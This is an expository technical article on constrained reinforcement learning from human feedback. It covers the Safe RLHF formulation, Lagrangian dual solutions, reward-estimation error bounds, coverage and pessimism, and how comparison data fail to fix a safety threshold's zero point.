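# Sample complexity and convergence of constrained reinforcement learning from human feedback

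## The constrained problem and its two kinds of error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model, usually a language model, on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers collect these judgements, fit a reward model that scores every output, and adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly. Constrained RLHF uses two scores, and training maximizes the average of one while keeping the average of the other at or above a required level. The scores usually measure helpfulness and safety, but the same mathematics applies to a system that should serve most of its users well without letting one group's satisfaction fall below a set minimum.

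The scores come from a limited number of human answers, so the trained model can err in two ways. It can do worse on the first score than the best permitted model, and it can fall short of the required level on the second. The theory of constrained RLHF is mostly about how large these errors can be, and how many human answers and how much computation it takes to reduce them.

### Two questions about the same pair of answers

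Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other is complete and well organised. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to explain why a single preference label is awkward. An annotator who must pick one winner has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and two careful annotators may weigh them differently. The difficulty mostly goes away if the annotator judges helpfulness and harm separately, because the complete answer is more helpful and the refusal is less harmful.

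*Safe RLHF* introduced the constrained formulation to RLHF. Its 70 annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, which produced two datasets over the same questions and answers. *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset paper with several of the same authors, had already separated the two rankings. Separating the rankings also made the data somewhat more consistent. Annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when asked for one overall preference.

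Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model gives more harmful answers higher scores. The safe/unsafe labels set its zero point, because training pushed the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Rankings alone cannot set a zero point, and a threshold means little without one.

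They then trained the language model to maximise average reward while keeping average cost under a threshold. The method penalised cost with a weight that rose when average cost was above the threshold and fell when it was below. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and ran three rounds of training. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human raters also found the final model more helpful.

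This is decent evidence that the recipe can work on one model and one family of prompts. It does not show how close the result came to the best permitted model, or what would happen with half the data. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the algorithm had no guaranteed rate of convergence. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, note that it has no theoretical guarantee for the policy it produces. Each team set out to supply the guarantee it found missing.

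### The problem in symbols

Latham and Moharrami (2026) give the cleanest version of the problem in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*. A prompt $x$ is drawn from a fixed distribution $d_0$. A policy $\pi$, such as a language model, assigns a probability $\pi(a\mid x)$ to each possible response $a$. The reference policy $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Every response has two hidden scores, the target reward $r_1(x,a)$ and the constraint reward $r_2(x,a)$.

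Nobody observes these scores directly. The data consist of comparisons, each one a human answer saying which of two responses is better on one criterion. The Bradley–Terry model links the answers to the scores:

$$P(a \text{ beats } a' \text{ on criterion } k) = \sigma\big(r_k(x,a)-r_k(x,a')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

People pick the higher-scoring response more reliably as the gap between the two scores grows. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being picked. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Nearly all the theory relies on this formula or something close to it. Liu and colleagues allow other increasing curves in place of $\sigma$, but the algorithm still needs the correct curve as an input.

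The training objective is the average target reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_1(x,a)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over prompts from $d_0$ and responses from $\pi$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}$. It equals zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that are rare under $\pi_0$. The KL weight $\eta>0$ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the trained model close to its starting point.

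The constraint is a floor on the average of the other score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_2(x,a)]\ \ge\ J_{\min}.$$

The problem is to maximise $J(\pi)$ over the policies that meet the threshold $J_{\min}$. *Safe RLHF* and related papers replace $r_2$ with a cost $c=-r_2$ and require the average cost to stay below a limit. The roles can also be swapped, so that the goal is to maximise safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness.

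### Why one number remains to be found

Searching over all policies under a constraint looks hard. The standard way round it is the Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the objective at a price $\lambda\ge 0$, the multiplier:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_2]-J_{\min}\big).$$

The objective now includes a bonus for exceeding the threshold and a penalty for falling short, each equal to $\lambda$ times the gap. For a fixed $\lambda$, this is ordinary unconstrained KL-regularised training on the combined reward $r_1+\lambda r_2$.

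That problem has an exact solution, which takes one line of algebra to check. Define the Gibbs policy

$$\pi_\lambda(a\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)\,\exp\!\big((r_1(x,a)+\lambda r_2(x,a))/\eta\big)}{Z_\lambda(x)},$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. It is the reference policy with extra weight on responses whose combined reward is high. Take logarithms of this definition and substitute, and for every prompt and every policy $\pi$

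$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r_1+\lambda r_2]-\eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\eta\log Z_\lambda(x)-\eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_\lambda).$$

Only the last term on the right-hand side depends on $\pi$. This term never improves the objective, and it is zero exactly when $\pi=\pi_\lambda$, so the Gibbs policy $\pi_\lambda$ is the unique best response to the multiplier $\lambda$.

Only $\lambda$ remains. Substituting the Gibbs policy back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of one variable, the dual function

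$$g(\lambda)=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\log Z_\lambda(x)-\lambda J_{\min},\qquad g'(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r_2]-J_{\min}.$$

The slope of the dual function is the amount by which the current Gibbs policy's average constraint reward exceeds the threshold, and it is negative if the policy falls short. Latham and Moharrami show that the second derivative is an average variance divided by $\eta$, so the function is convex and raising $\lambda$ never lowers the average constraint reward. The problem over all policies therefore reduces to minimizing a convex function of one variable. If $\lambda=0$ already meets the threshold, the solver stops there; otherwise it raises $\lambda$ until the slope reaches zero.

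The search needs a bottom to find, and Slater's condition guarantees one. It requires some policy $\tilde\pi$ with $\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[r_2]\ge J_{\min}+\rho$ for some $\rho>0$. This $\rho$ is the Slater margin, the room by which at least one policy can beat the threshold. It also caps the best multiplier:

$$\lambda^*\le \frac{g(0)-J(\tilde\pi)}{\rho}.$$

If the threshold is close to the limit of what any policy can achieve, $\rho$ is small and the Lagrange multiplier can be very large. Du and colleagues argue that the condition is reasonable for safety, since a model that refuses harmful questions satisfies it, even if the model is not very helpful.

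An invented example has one prompt and two possible responses, a full answer with $r_1=1$ and $r_2=-1$ and a refusal with $r_1=0$ and $r_2=1$. The reference policy gives the full answer 80% of the time, the KL weight is 1 and the threshold is 0. With $\lambda=0$, the Gibbs policy gives the full answer 92% of the time, for an average constraint reward of $-0.83$. The refusal becomes more likely as $\lambda$ rises, and at $\lambda\approx1.19$ the two responses are equally likely and the average is exactly 0. Always refusing would exceed the threshold by 1, so the Slater margin is at least 1 and the cap on the multiplier is about 2.47.

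*Safe RLHF* has this structure but does not use this exact solution. Dai and colleagues trained a neural network with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, so each update only moves the policy part of the way towards the Gibbs policy. They alternated these updates with changes to $\lambda$ based on a moving average of the cost model's outputs. They also split the KL penalty evenly between reward and cost and divided the total by $1+\lambda$. Relative to the combined reward, the KL weight therefore grows in proportion to $1+\lambda$, whereas the theory holds it fixed. Because of these differences, theorems about Gibbs policies do not directly describe the original training runs.

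In the same paper, Dai and colleagues fixed the weight on cost at seven values from 0.01 to 100, and none matched the adaptive multiplier with GPT-4 as the judge. This seems odd because, in the idealised problem, a fixed weight does just as well if it equals $\lambda^*$. Perhaps the coarse grid missed the right value, or perhaps the fixed-weight PPO runs stopped short of their exact solutions, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

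### Suboptimality and constraint violation

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy that meets the constraint and $\hat\pi$ the policy that training delivers. The two errors are

$$\text{suboptimality}=J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi),\qquad \text{constraint violation}=\big[J_{\min}-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r_2]\big]_+,$$

where $[z]_+$ means $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. Both definitions use the true rewards. A developer with real preference data has only fitted reward models, and a shortfall measured with one of those is an estimated violation, which can be zero when the true one is not.

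Suboptimality on its own is easy to misread, because a policy that breaks the constraint can beat the best policy that respects it. In the two-response example:

| Policy | Chance of full answer | Objective $J$ | Average constraint reward | Suboptimality | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 80% | 0.80 | −0.60 | −0.52 | 0.60 |
| Gibbs policy, $\lambda=0$ | 92% | 0.86 | −0.83 | −0.59 | 0.83 |
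| Gibbs policy, $\lambda=1.19$ | 50% | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gibbs policy, $\lambda=2$ | 17% | −0.76 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 0.00 |
| Always refuse | 0% | −1.61 | 1.00 | 1.89 | 0.00 |

Ranking policies by suboptimality alone puts the one that ignores the constraint first, and ranking them by violation alone puts a policy that always refuses in a tie for first. Latham and Moharrami likewise note that their theorem bounds the objective gap on only one side, so readers must consider that bound together with the one on feasibility. When a plot shows suboptimality below zero, the learned policy is usually violating the constraint, so the result should not count as a success.

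It also matters which policy a theorem covers. Latham and Moharrami bound both errors for the last policy their solver reaches. Du and colleagues return one policy drawn at random from all those the solver visited. Liu and colleagues, who work without the KL penalty, average the constraint reward over the whole run before comparing it with the threshold. Such an average can meet the threshold even when many individual policies miss it, because others exceed it by enough to compensate. A bound on the model being shipped is more useful to someone who has to ship just one.

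### What an average leaves open

The policy with $\lambda=1.19$ in the table has zero suboptimality and zero violation, yet it gives the harmful answer half the time. This is possible because the constraint only requires an average of at least 0, and each refusal offsets one full answer. The effect can be harder to see across many prompts, where very safe replies to cooking questions can offset dangerous replies to questions about weapons.

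Dai and colleagues originally required the cost of every response to every prompt to be at most zero. Because a condition on all possible responses is difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning, they relaxed it to a limit on the average cost, with an adjustable offset to control how often harmful responses occur. In the last two rounds they required an average cost of at most −3, well below the safety boundary of zero. Most later work, including all the theory here, adopted the relaxed version. Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee applies to an expectation under the prompt distribution $d_0$. It does not cover any single prompt or response, or a different mix of prompts.

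*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) gives evidence that this happens in practice and calls it "safety compensation". Near the end of fine-tuning with the average constraint, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few under the paper's own method. That method replaces the cost $c$ with its positive part, $\max\{c,0\}$, before averaging. No response can then contribute a negative amount, so the average can be zero only if every response the policy produces has a cost of at most zero.

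The one-third figure is much higher than the 2.45% in *Safe RLHF*, but the two measure different things. The first is the unsafe share of training samples in a later group's comparison run. The second comes from human labels on an evaluation set, after three rounds of training with new adversarial prompts and a stricter threshold. A strict threshold on the average probably does reduce the harmful share, but by how much depends on how the scores spread around their average, which the constraint does not control.

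*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions two other replacements for the average, a high-confidence safety guarantee in HC-RLHF and a condition on the distribution of costs in RAD. Each changes the problem, so a bound on constraint violation as defined above does not automatically carry over.

### Where the errors come from

Suppose a developer trains a policy and both errors turn out larger than hoped. Three things could be responsible.

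If there are too few comparisons, or if they have poor coverage, meaning that the compared pairs don't span the responses on which the learned policy will rely, the fitted rewards differ from the true ones. Even a perfect solver then solves a slightly wrong problem. The central question of the theory is how the size of this error depends on the data.

The solver may also have stopped before its multiplier got close to the value that minimizes the dual function. The policy then gives the constraint the wrong weight.

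The remaining source of error is sampling during training. To update $\lambda$, the solver needs the average constraint reward of the current policy. A computer can calculate that average exactly with 100 prompts and 10 possible responses, but a language model has far too many possible responses, so the solver has to draw some and average over those. Latham and Moharrami assume exact averages, which removes this error from their bounds and limits how directly the bounds apply to open-ended text generation. Du and colleagues include this error. Their algorithm draws a batch of responses at every step and asks people several times whether each one is safe, and their theorem has separate terms for the batch size and the number of answers per response. Liu and colleagues, who study interactions that continue indefinitely, have a further term for cutting each interaction off after a finite number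 of steps.

Sample complexity is the amount of data, usually the number of human answers, that a method needs to bring its errors below a given level. Convergence concerns how many steps the solver needs to get close to the solution of the problem it has been given. With a fixed dataset, a solver can converge perfectly to a policy that violates the true constraint, because it is solving an estimated problem, and running it for more steps won't correct the estimate. A training curve that flattens out at zero estimated violation is therefore evidence of convergence, but not evidence that the policy satisfies the true constraint.

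The timing of the human answers determines how separate the data and solver-step budgets are. In the offline setting, the developer has a fixed set of comparisons. Latham and Moharrami study this setting, with pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy and one answer per criterion for each pair. The amount of data and the number of solver steps are separate quantities here, but the developer cannot collect more comparisons to fix poor coverage.

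In the online setting, people answer new questions while training runs. In Liu and colleagues' method, the current policy generates new trajectories (whole sequences of interaction) at each iteration, and human evaluators compare them. The data can therefore cover the policy's behaviour as it changes, but every solver step requires more human answers, so slow convergence increases the amount of labelling. Du and colleagues also analyse an online variant, which steers data collection towards responses that the existing comparisons cover badly. Its bounds don't depend on how well the original dataset covered those responses.

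Real systems often fall between offline and online. *Safe RLHF* keeps its preference data fixed within a round and collects new comparisons from the latest model between rounds, though Latham and Moharrami list it as online. The main algorithm of Du and colleagues learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but its multiplier updates need fresh safe/unsafe answers at every step. Their experiments avoided this by either fixing the multiplier at a value between 1 and 4 or using a published cost model in place of human annotators, and the theorem covers neither version.

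## Estimating the rewards and setting the threshold

A developer with a fixed set of comparisons first has to turn them into two reward functions.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The theory starts from a feature map $\phi(x,a)$, which describes a prompt $x$ and a response $a$ with $d$ numbers. For a language model, these numbers usually come from the network with its last layer removed. Each reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r_k(x,a)=\langle\theta_k,\phi(x,a)\rangle$, so the unknown is the vector $\theta_k$ of $d$ weights. Latham and Moharrami assume that every feature vector has length at most 1 and every weight vector has length at most $B$, which keeps all rewards between $-B$ and $B$.

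Under the Bradley–Terry model, the answer to comparison $i$ depends only on the feature difference $\Delta_i=\phi(x_i,a_i^{(1)})-\phi(x_i,a_i^{(2)})$. Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the recorded answers most probable:

$$\hat\theta_k=\arg\max_{\|\theta\|\le B}\ \sum_{i=1}^N\Big[y_{i,k}\log\sigma(\langle\theta,\Delta_i\rangle)+(1-y_{i,k})\log\sigma(-\langle\theta,\Delta_i\rangle)\Big].$$

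Here $y_{i,k}$ is 1 if the annotator preferred the first response on criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise. The estimate comes from ordinary logistic regression without an intercept, which the developer runs once per criterion. The same annotator can answer both questions about a pair, because the guarantee holds under any dependence between the two answers.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bounded the error of this estimate, and Latham and Moharrami build on their bound. Let $\Sigma_N=\frac1N\sum_i\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top$ be the covariance of the compared pairs. If it has full rank, then with probability at least $1-2\delta/3$ both estimates satisfy

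$$\|\hat\theta_k-\theta_k^*\|_{\Sigma_N}\ \le\ \beta_N=\frac{C}{\gamma_B}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(3/\delta)}{N}},\qquad \gamma_B=\frac{1}{2+e^{2B}+e^{-2B}},$$

where $\theta_k^*$ holds the true weights and $C$ is a constant with no stated value. The norm on the left, $\|v\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}$, is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gap over the compared pairs. If the pairs don't span all $d$ directions, adding a small multiple $\nu$ of the identity matrix to $\Sigma_N$ repairs the formula. It also adds $\nu B^2$ under the square root, so $\nu$ has to shrink about as fast as $1/N$.

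A trained policy will produce responses that nobody compared, so the developer needs a bound for every response. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives one:

$$|\hat r_k(x,a)-r_k(x,a)|\ \le\ \beta_N\,\|\phi(x,a)\|_{\Sigma_N^{-1}}\ \le\ \frac{\beta_N}{\sqrt{s_N}},$$

where $s_N$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_N$. This eigenvalue measures how much the compared pairs differ along the direction in which they differ least. If they barely differ in some direction, the data hardly constrain the weights there, and a response that lies far along that direction can have a badly wrong score. Writing $s$ for the same eigenvalue in an infinitely large dataset, the error in any single reward is of order

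$$\varepsilon\ \sim\ \frac{1}{\gamma_B}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N s}}.$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons. Raising the confidence requires a smaller increase. With $d=10$, cutting $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the required $N$ by about 28%.

All of this assumes that the true rewards are weighted sums of the chosen features. Latham and Moharrami warn that freezing a neural encoder and fitting a linear layer on top doesn't make this true, and that the bound doesn't automatically cover a reward network whose layers all train together. If the assumption fails, part of the error can remain no matter how many comparisons the developer collects.

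### What each factor costs

The curvature $\gamma_B$ usually increases the required number of samples more than any other factor. It equals the variance of a yes/no answer about two responses whose rewards differ by $2B$, the largest gap the model allows.

| $B$ | Largest gap | Chance that the better response wins | $\gamma_B$ | Comparisons needed, relative to $B=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.29 |
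| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 35 |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | about 1,800 |

The number of comparisons needed rises this fast because lopsided comparisons carry little information. Reward gaps of 4 and 5 correspond to winning 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, which take many comparisons to tell apart. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the exponential dependence on the reward range as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model and present in all prior work.

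In the pairwise lemma of the original paper, Zhu and colleagues give the exponent in $\gamma_B$ as $B$ (for features of length at most 1), although the gap between two rewards can reach $2B$. Their later theorem on rankings has $2B$, and Latham and Moharrami also use $2B$. At $B=1$, using the smaller exponent would understate the required number of comparisons by a factor of about 3.5.

The error formula also uses $s$, a property of the sampling process, while the actual estimate depends on the pairs that happened to turn up. Latham and Moharrami show that the sampled eigenvalue is at least $s/2$, with probability at least $1-\delta/3$, once

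$$N\ \ge\ \frac{32}{s}\ln\frac{3d}{\delta}.$$

With $d=10$, $s=0.2$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 1,020 comparisons. Below that number the stated rate doesn't apply at all.

The value $s=0.2$ is generous, since it is the largest possible with 10 features when both responses come from the reference policy. For two independent draws from the same policy, the average squared length of the feature difference is twice the variance of the features, so it is at most 2 when features have length at most 1. This average equals the sum of the $d$ eigenvalues, and the smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed their mean, so $s\le 2/d$.

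With 100 features, $s$ is at most 0.02 and the condition rises to about 13,900 comparisons. The error formula also makes the required $N$ grow in proportion to $d/s$, and since $1/s$ is at least $d/2$, $N$ grows at least as fast as $d^2$. Latham and Moharrami's conclusion summarises the statistical error as roughly $\sqrt{d/N}$, which makes the required $N$ look linear in $d$ if one treats $s$ as a constant. They warn about this in the body of the paper. Choosing the pairs deliberately, instead of sampling both responses from the reference policy, only raises the ceiling on $s$ from $2/d$ to $4/d$, but it can help a great deal when the reference policy gives an $s$ far below $2/d$.

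None of these formulas gives an actual error, because $C$ is unspecified. An appendix by Latham and Moharrami replaces it with numbers that a developer can compute, using what they call a Fisher–Bernstein argument. The result is the smaller of two bounds. The simpler one is

$$\|\hat\theta_k-\theta_k^*\|_{\Sigma_N}\le\frac1{\gamma_B}\sqrt{\frac{2q}{N}},\qquad q=\operatorname{rank}(\Sigma_N)\log5+\log\frac{12}{\delta}.$$

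In the example with $d=10$, $s=0.2$, $\delta=0.05$ and $B=1$, this gives 1.96 at $N=1{,}024$. Dividing by $\sqrt{s/2}$ gives a bound of 6.2 on the error in a single reward, which is uninformative because two numbers between $-1$ and 1 differ by at most 2. The bound falls below 2 at about 9,800 comparisons. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.5 takes about 157,000 comparisons, and 0.1 takes 3.9 million. For large samples, the eigenvalue will be close to $s$ rather than $s/2$, which at best halves these counts.

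The other bound grows more slowly with $B$. Its leading term replaces $1/\gamma_B$ with a factor of order $(1+B)/\sqrt{\gamma_B}$, but the bound also adds a remainder that shrinks as $1/N$. With the constants as printed, this leading term is smaller than the simple bound only when $B$ exceeds about 3.3. At $B=4$ it would cut the required comparisons by about two thirds, but at $B=1$ or $B=2$ it doesn't help, however large $N$ is. For modest rewards, the practical gain from the appendix is the explicit constant and a bound that still holds when the compared pairs don't span every direction.

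The error bound in this kind of guarantee can be much larger than the typical error. In the same example at $N=1{,}024$, the usual large-sample approximation for logistic regression gives a root-mean-square error of 0.20 to 0.31 over the compared pairs, compared with the guaranteed 1.96. A developer who used the bound to decide how much data to collect would collect roughly 40 to 100 times more than the typical case needs. The theory is more reliable as a guide to what makes estimation harder, such as large reward gaps, many features and pairs that are too similar.

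### Full support is not good coverage

Latham and Moharrami assume that the reference policy gives every response some positive probability. This keeps the KL divergence finite but, as they point out, doesn't guarantee good coverage. In the earlier two-response example, the reference policy refuses 20% of the time, so 32% of independently sampled pairs contain one refusal and one full answer. Only those pairs provide information about the difference between the two responses. If the reference policy refused 1% of the time, about 2% of pairs would be informative, and the developer would need about 16 times as many comparisons to learn as much.

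Constrained training tends to make this worse because it favours responses with a high constraint reward, which a model that needs a safety constraint may rarely produce on its own.

A decomposition in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) helps to show which responses really need coverage. Take a single reward $r$, an estimate $\hat r$, the Gibbs policy $\hat\pi$ for that estimate, and any other policy $\pi$ as a comparator. Then

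$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\hat r]+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\hat\pi).$$

The first term is the estimation error on a fixed comparator, which is small if the data cover that comparator well. The second term is the error on the learned policy, which is harder to control because the policy was selected for its high estimated reward. If a rarely compared response has an inflated score by chance, the policy will move towards it.

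The standard remedy is pessimism, in which the developer subtracts a margin from each estimated reward, larger where there is less data, so that the result is a lower bound on the true reward with high probability. The second term then can't be positive, and the data need to cover only the comparator. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses where picking the one with the highest maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. In the same problem, the loss of their pessimistic version shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. The example has no KL penalty, so it doesn't show that Latham and Moharrami's method would fail in this way.

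Huang and colleagues measure coverage with the coefficient $\mathcal{C}^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_0(a\mid x)]$, which is 1 for the reference policy and grows as $\pi$ relies on responses that are rare in the data. Suppose the reference policy gives a full answer 79.9% of the time, a refusal 20% and a garbled reply 0.1%. A policy that splits evenly between full answers and refusals has a coefficient of about 1.6, while one that always produces garbled text has a coefficient of 1,000. Methods without pessimism typically need a sample size that scales with the largest coefficient over all policies, whereas a pessimistic method needs one that scales with the coefficient of whatever policy it aims to match, which would not be the garbled one here.

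Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty discourages rare responses too weakly. With rewards between 0 and $R$ and KL weight $\eta$, the best KL-regularised policy can raise the probability of a response by a factor of up to about $e^{R/\eta}$, which is about 22,000 for $R=1$ and $\eta=0.1$. Their alternative adds a chi-squared penalty, which equals the coverage coefficient up to a constant. This limits the factor to the order of $1+R/\eta$, or 11 for the same values.

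Huang and colleagues build this penalty into Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The change takes one line of code, which replaces DPO's logarithm of $\pi/\pi_0$ with the ratio plus its logarithm. The resulting guarantee scales with only the comparator's coefficient, although it still depends exponentially on the reward range. The best penalty weight also depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data.

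*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) obtains a similar guarantee without assuming linear rewards. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function that explains the comparisons nearly as well as the best one. It then looks for the policy that performs best, relative to a reference distribution, under the least favourable of these functions. This search is computationally hard in general. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses adversarial training to implement a conservative policy of this kind in practice.

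Coverage is even harder to achieve when annotators compare whole sequences of actions. Zhan and colleagues show that a dataset can cover every individual step to within a factor of $C$ but cover entire sequences of $H$ steps only to within $C^H$. For example, if $C = 2$ and $H = 10$, the factor for the sequence can be 1,024. They also prove that good step-by-step coverage isn't enough for learning from sequence comparisons, so no algorithm can avoid the problem without further assumptions.

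These guarantees from Zhan and colleagues and Huang and colleagues concern a single reward. Latham and Moharrami handle the constraint, but their main bound uses the largest error over all responses, so it needs coverage in every feature direction. They cite Hong and Tewari (2025), who give guarantees for offline constrained reinforcement learning under partial coverage, and Wachi and colleagues (2024), who bound both optimality and violation for their constrained alignment method, SACPO. Latham and Moharrami also show that their dual problem still has only one variable if a chi-squared penalty replaces the KL penalty. However, the sharper part of their error bound is specific to KL and would need a replacement.

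For linear rewards, a constrained version of pessimism looks achievable. The confidence bound puts the estimated average of reward $k$ under a policy $\pi$ within $b_k(\pi)=\beta_N\|\mathbb{E}_\pi\phi\|_{\Sigma_N^{-1}}$ of its true average. Suppose the developer maximises the estimated objective minus $b_1(\pi)$, and requires the estimated constraint reward minus $b_2(\pi)$ to reach the threshold. If the bound holds, the chosen policy meets the true threshold. Its true objective is also at most $2b_1(\pi)$ below that of any comparator $\pi$ whose true constraint reward exceeds the threshold by at least $2b_2(\pi)$, so the loss depends on how well the data cover that comparator. Computing the policy is harder, because the margins depend on the policy as a whole and the best response to a given multiplier is no longer a Gibbs policy with a fixed reward for each response.

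### Comparisons cannot locate the threshold

Even if every comparison probability were known exactly, the rewards would be determined only up to a shift that depends on the prompt. The probabilities depend only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so adding any amount $b(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$ leaves them unchanged. Shifting the target reward this way changes every policy's objective equally and preserves the ranking of policies, but shifting the constraint reward changes which policies are permitted.

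In the two-response example, an annotator judging safety prefers the refusal 88% of the time. The next table keeps the threshold at 0 and adds a constant to both constraint rewards, which leaves that 88% unchanged in every row.

| Constant added | Full answer, refusal | Average for a 50/50 policy | Its violation | Chance of a full answer in the best permitted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0, 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 92% |
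| +0.5 | −0.5, 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 75% |
| 0 | −1, 1 | 0.0 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | −1.5, 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| −1.5 | −2.5, −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | no policy qualifies |

The constraint has no effect in the top row, while in the bottom row even a policy that always refuses violates it. A developer cannot determine which row is correct from comparison data, no matter how much they collect.

The linear model can hide this problem. Latham and Moharrami assume that the feature differences span all $d$ directions, which rules out a free offset. Only one weight vector is then consistent with the true comparison probabilities, so the comparisons seem to fix the reward's level as well. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Their difference is $(0,1)$, so the weight on the first feature never affects a comparison. Dropping that feature makes the remaining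 weight identifiable, but also sets the offset to zero by assumption. The reward is then zero wherever the encoder outputs a zero vector, which has nothing to do with safety. Latham and Moharrami therefore require the threshold to be on the same calibrated scale as the true constraint reward, and leave the calibration to the user.

For unconstrained problems, Zhu and colleagues subtract a reference vector from all features, and Zhan and colleagues subtract the average reward of a reference distribution, because comparisons can't bound the reward of a single trajectory. Neither subtraction changes which policy is best. With an absolute threshold, however, the same subtraction would move the constraint, so the developer needs another way to set the zero point.

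### Three ways to set it

The cheapest option is to state the requirement relative to the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_2]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r_2]\ \ge\ \Delta_{\min}.$$

Latham and Moharrami mention this version and note that any offset $b(x)$ cancels from it, but their theorems cover a different constraint. In the example, the reference policy's average is $-0.6$ before any shift. Requiring an improvement of 0.6 allows a 50% chance of a full answer in every row of the table. The requirement is also easier to estimate near the reference policy, because the error now depends on $\mathbb{E}_\pi\phi-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\phi$, which is zero when the two policies are the same.

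Setting the threshold as an improvement over the reference policy assumes that someone already knows how safe that policy is. If the policy gave the full answer 99% of the time instead of 80%, the same improvement of 0.6 would still permit a full answer 69% of the time. This form suits a developer who wants to avoid making an acceptable model worse, but it is a poor fit for one who starts from an unsafe model and has to meet an outside standard. The level of safety that a given $\Delta_{\min}$ requires also changes whenever the starting model does.

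A separate safe/unsafe label for each response gives the constraint an absolute zero, which is how Dai and colleagues calibrated their cost model. The natural way to combine labels with comparisons is to assume that an annotator calls a response safe with probability $\sigma(r_2(x,a))$, so that a reward of zero means an even chance of either label. This requires annotators to agree on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and that boundary has to be the one the developer cares about. If the threshold is not zero, labels and comparisons must also share a scale. If people are noisier when they label single responses than when they compare two, the zero point stays the same but a threshold of 1 means something different in each dataset.

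Labels on difficult cases help most in estimating the threshold. Suppose the reward differences are known and only one common offset is missing. Estimating it to a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 labels if the responses are right at the boundary, where annotators split evenly, and about 5,700 if they are four units away, where 98% of annotators agree. A large dataset of obviously safe and obviously dangerous responses can therefore still give a poor estimate of the threshold.

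A developer can instead pick a borderline response, one that is just acceptable, define its constraint reward as zero and have annotators compare other responses with it. This is mathematically close to safe/unsafe labeling, in which annotators in effect compare each response with an imagined borderline case. Writing the case down makes the standard explicit and keeps all the data in one format. The hard part is then choosing the borderline response. Because the offset can differ between prompts, each prompt needs its own borderline response unless annotators can compare responses to different prompts. Zhu and colleagues say that their results extend easily to such comparisons, but whether people can make them consistently has to be tested.

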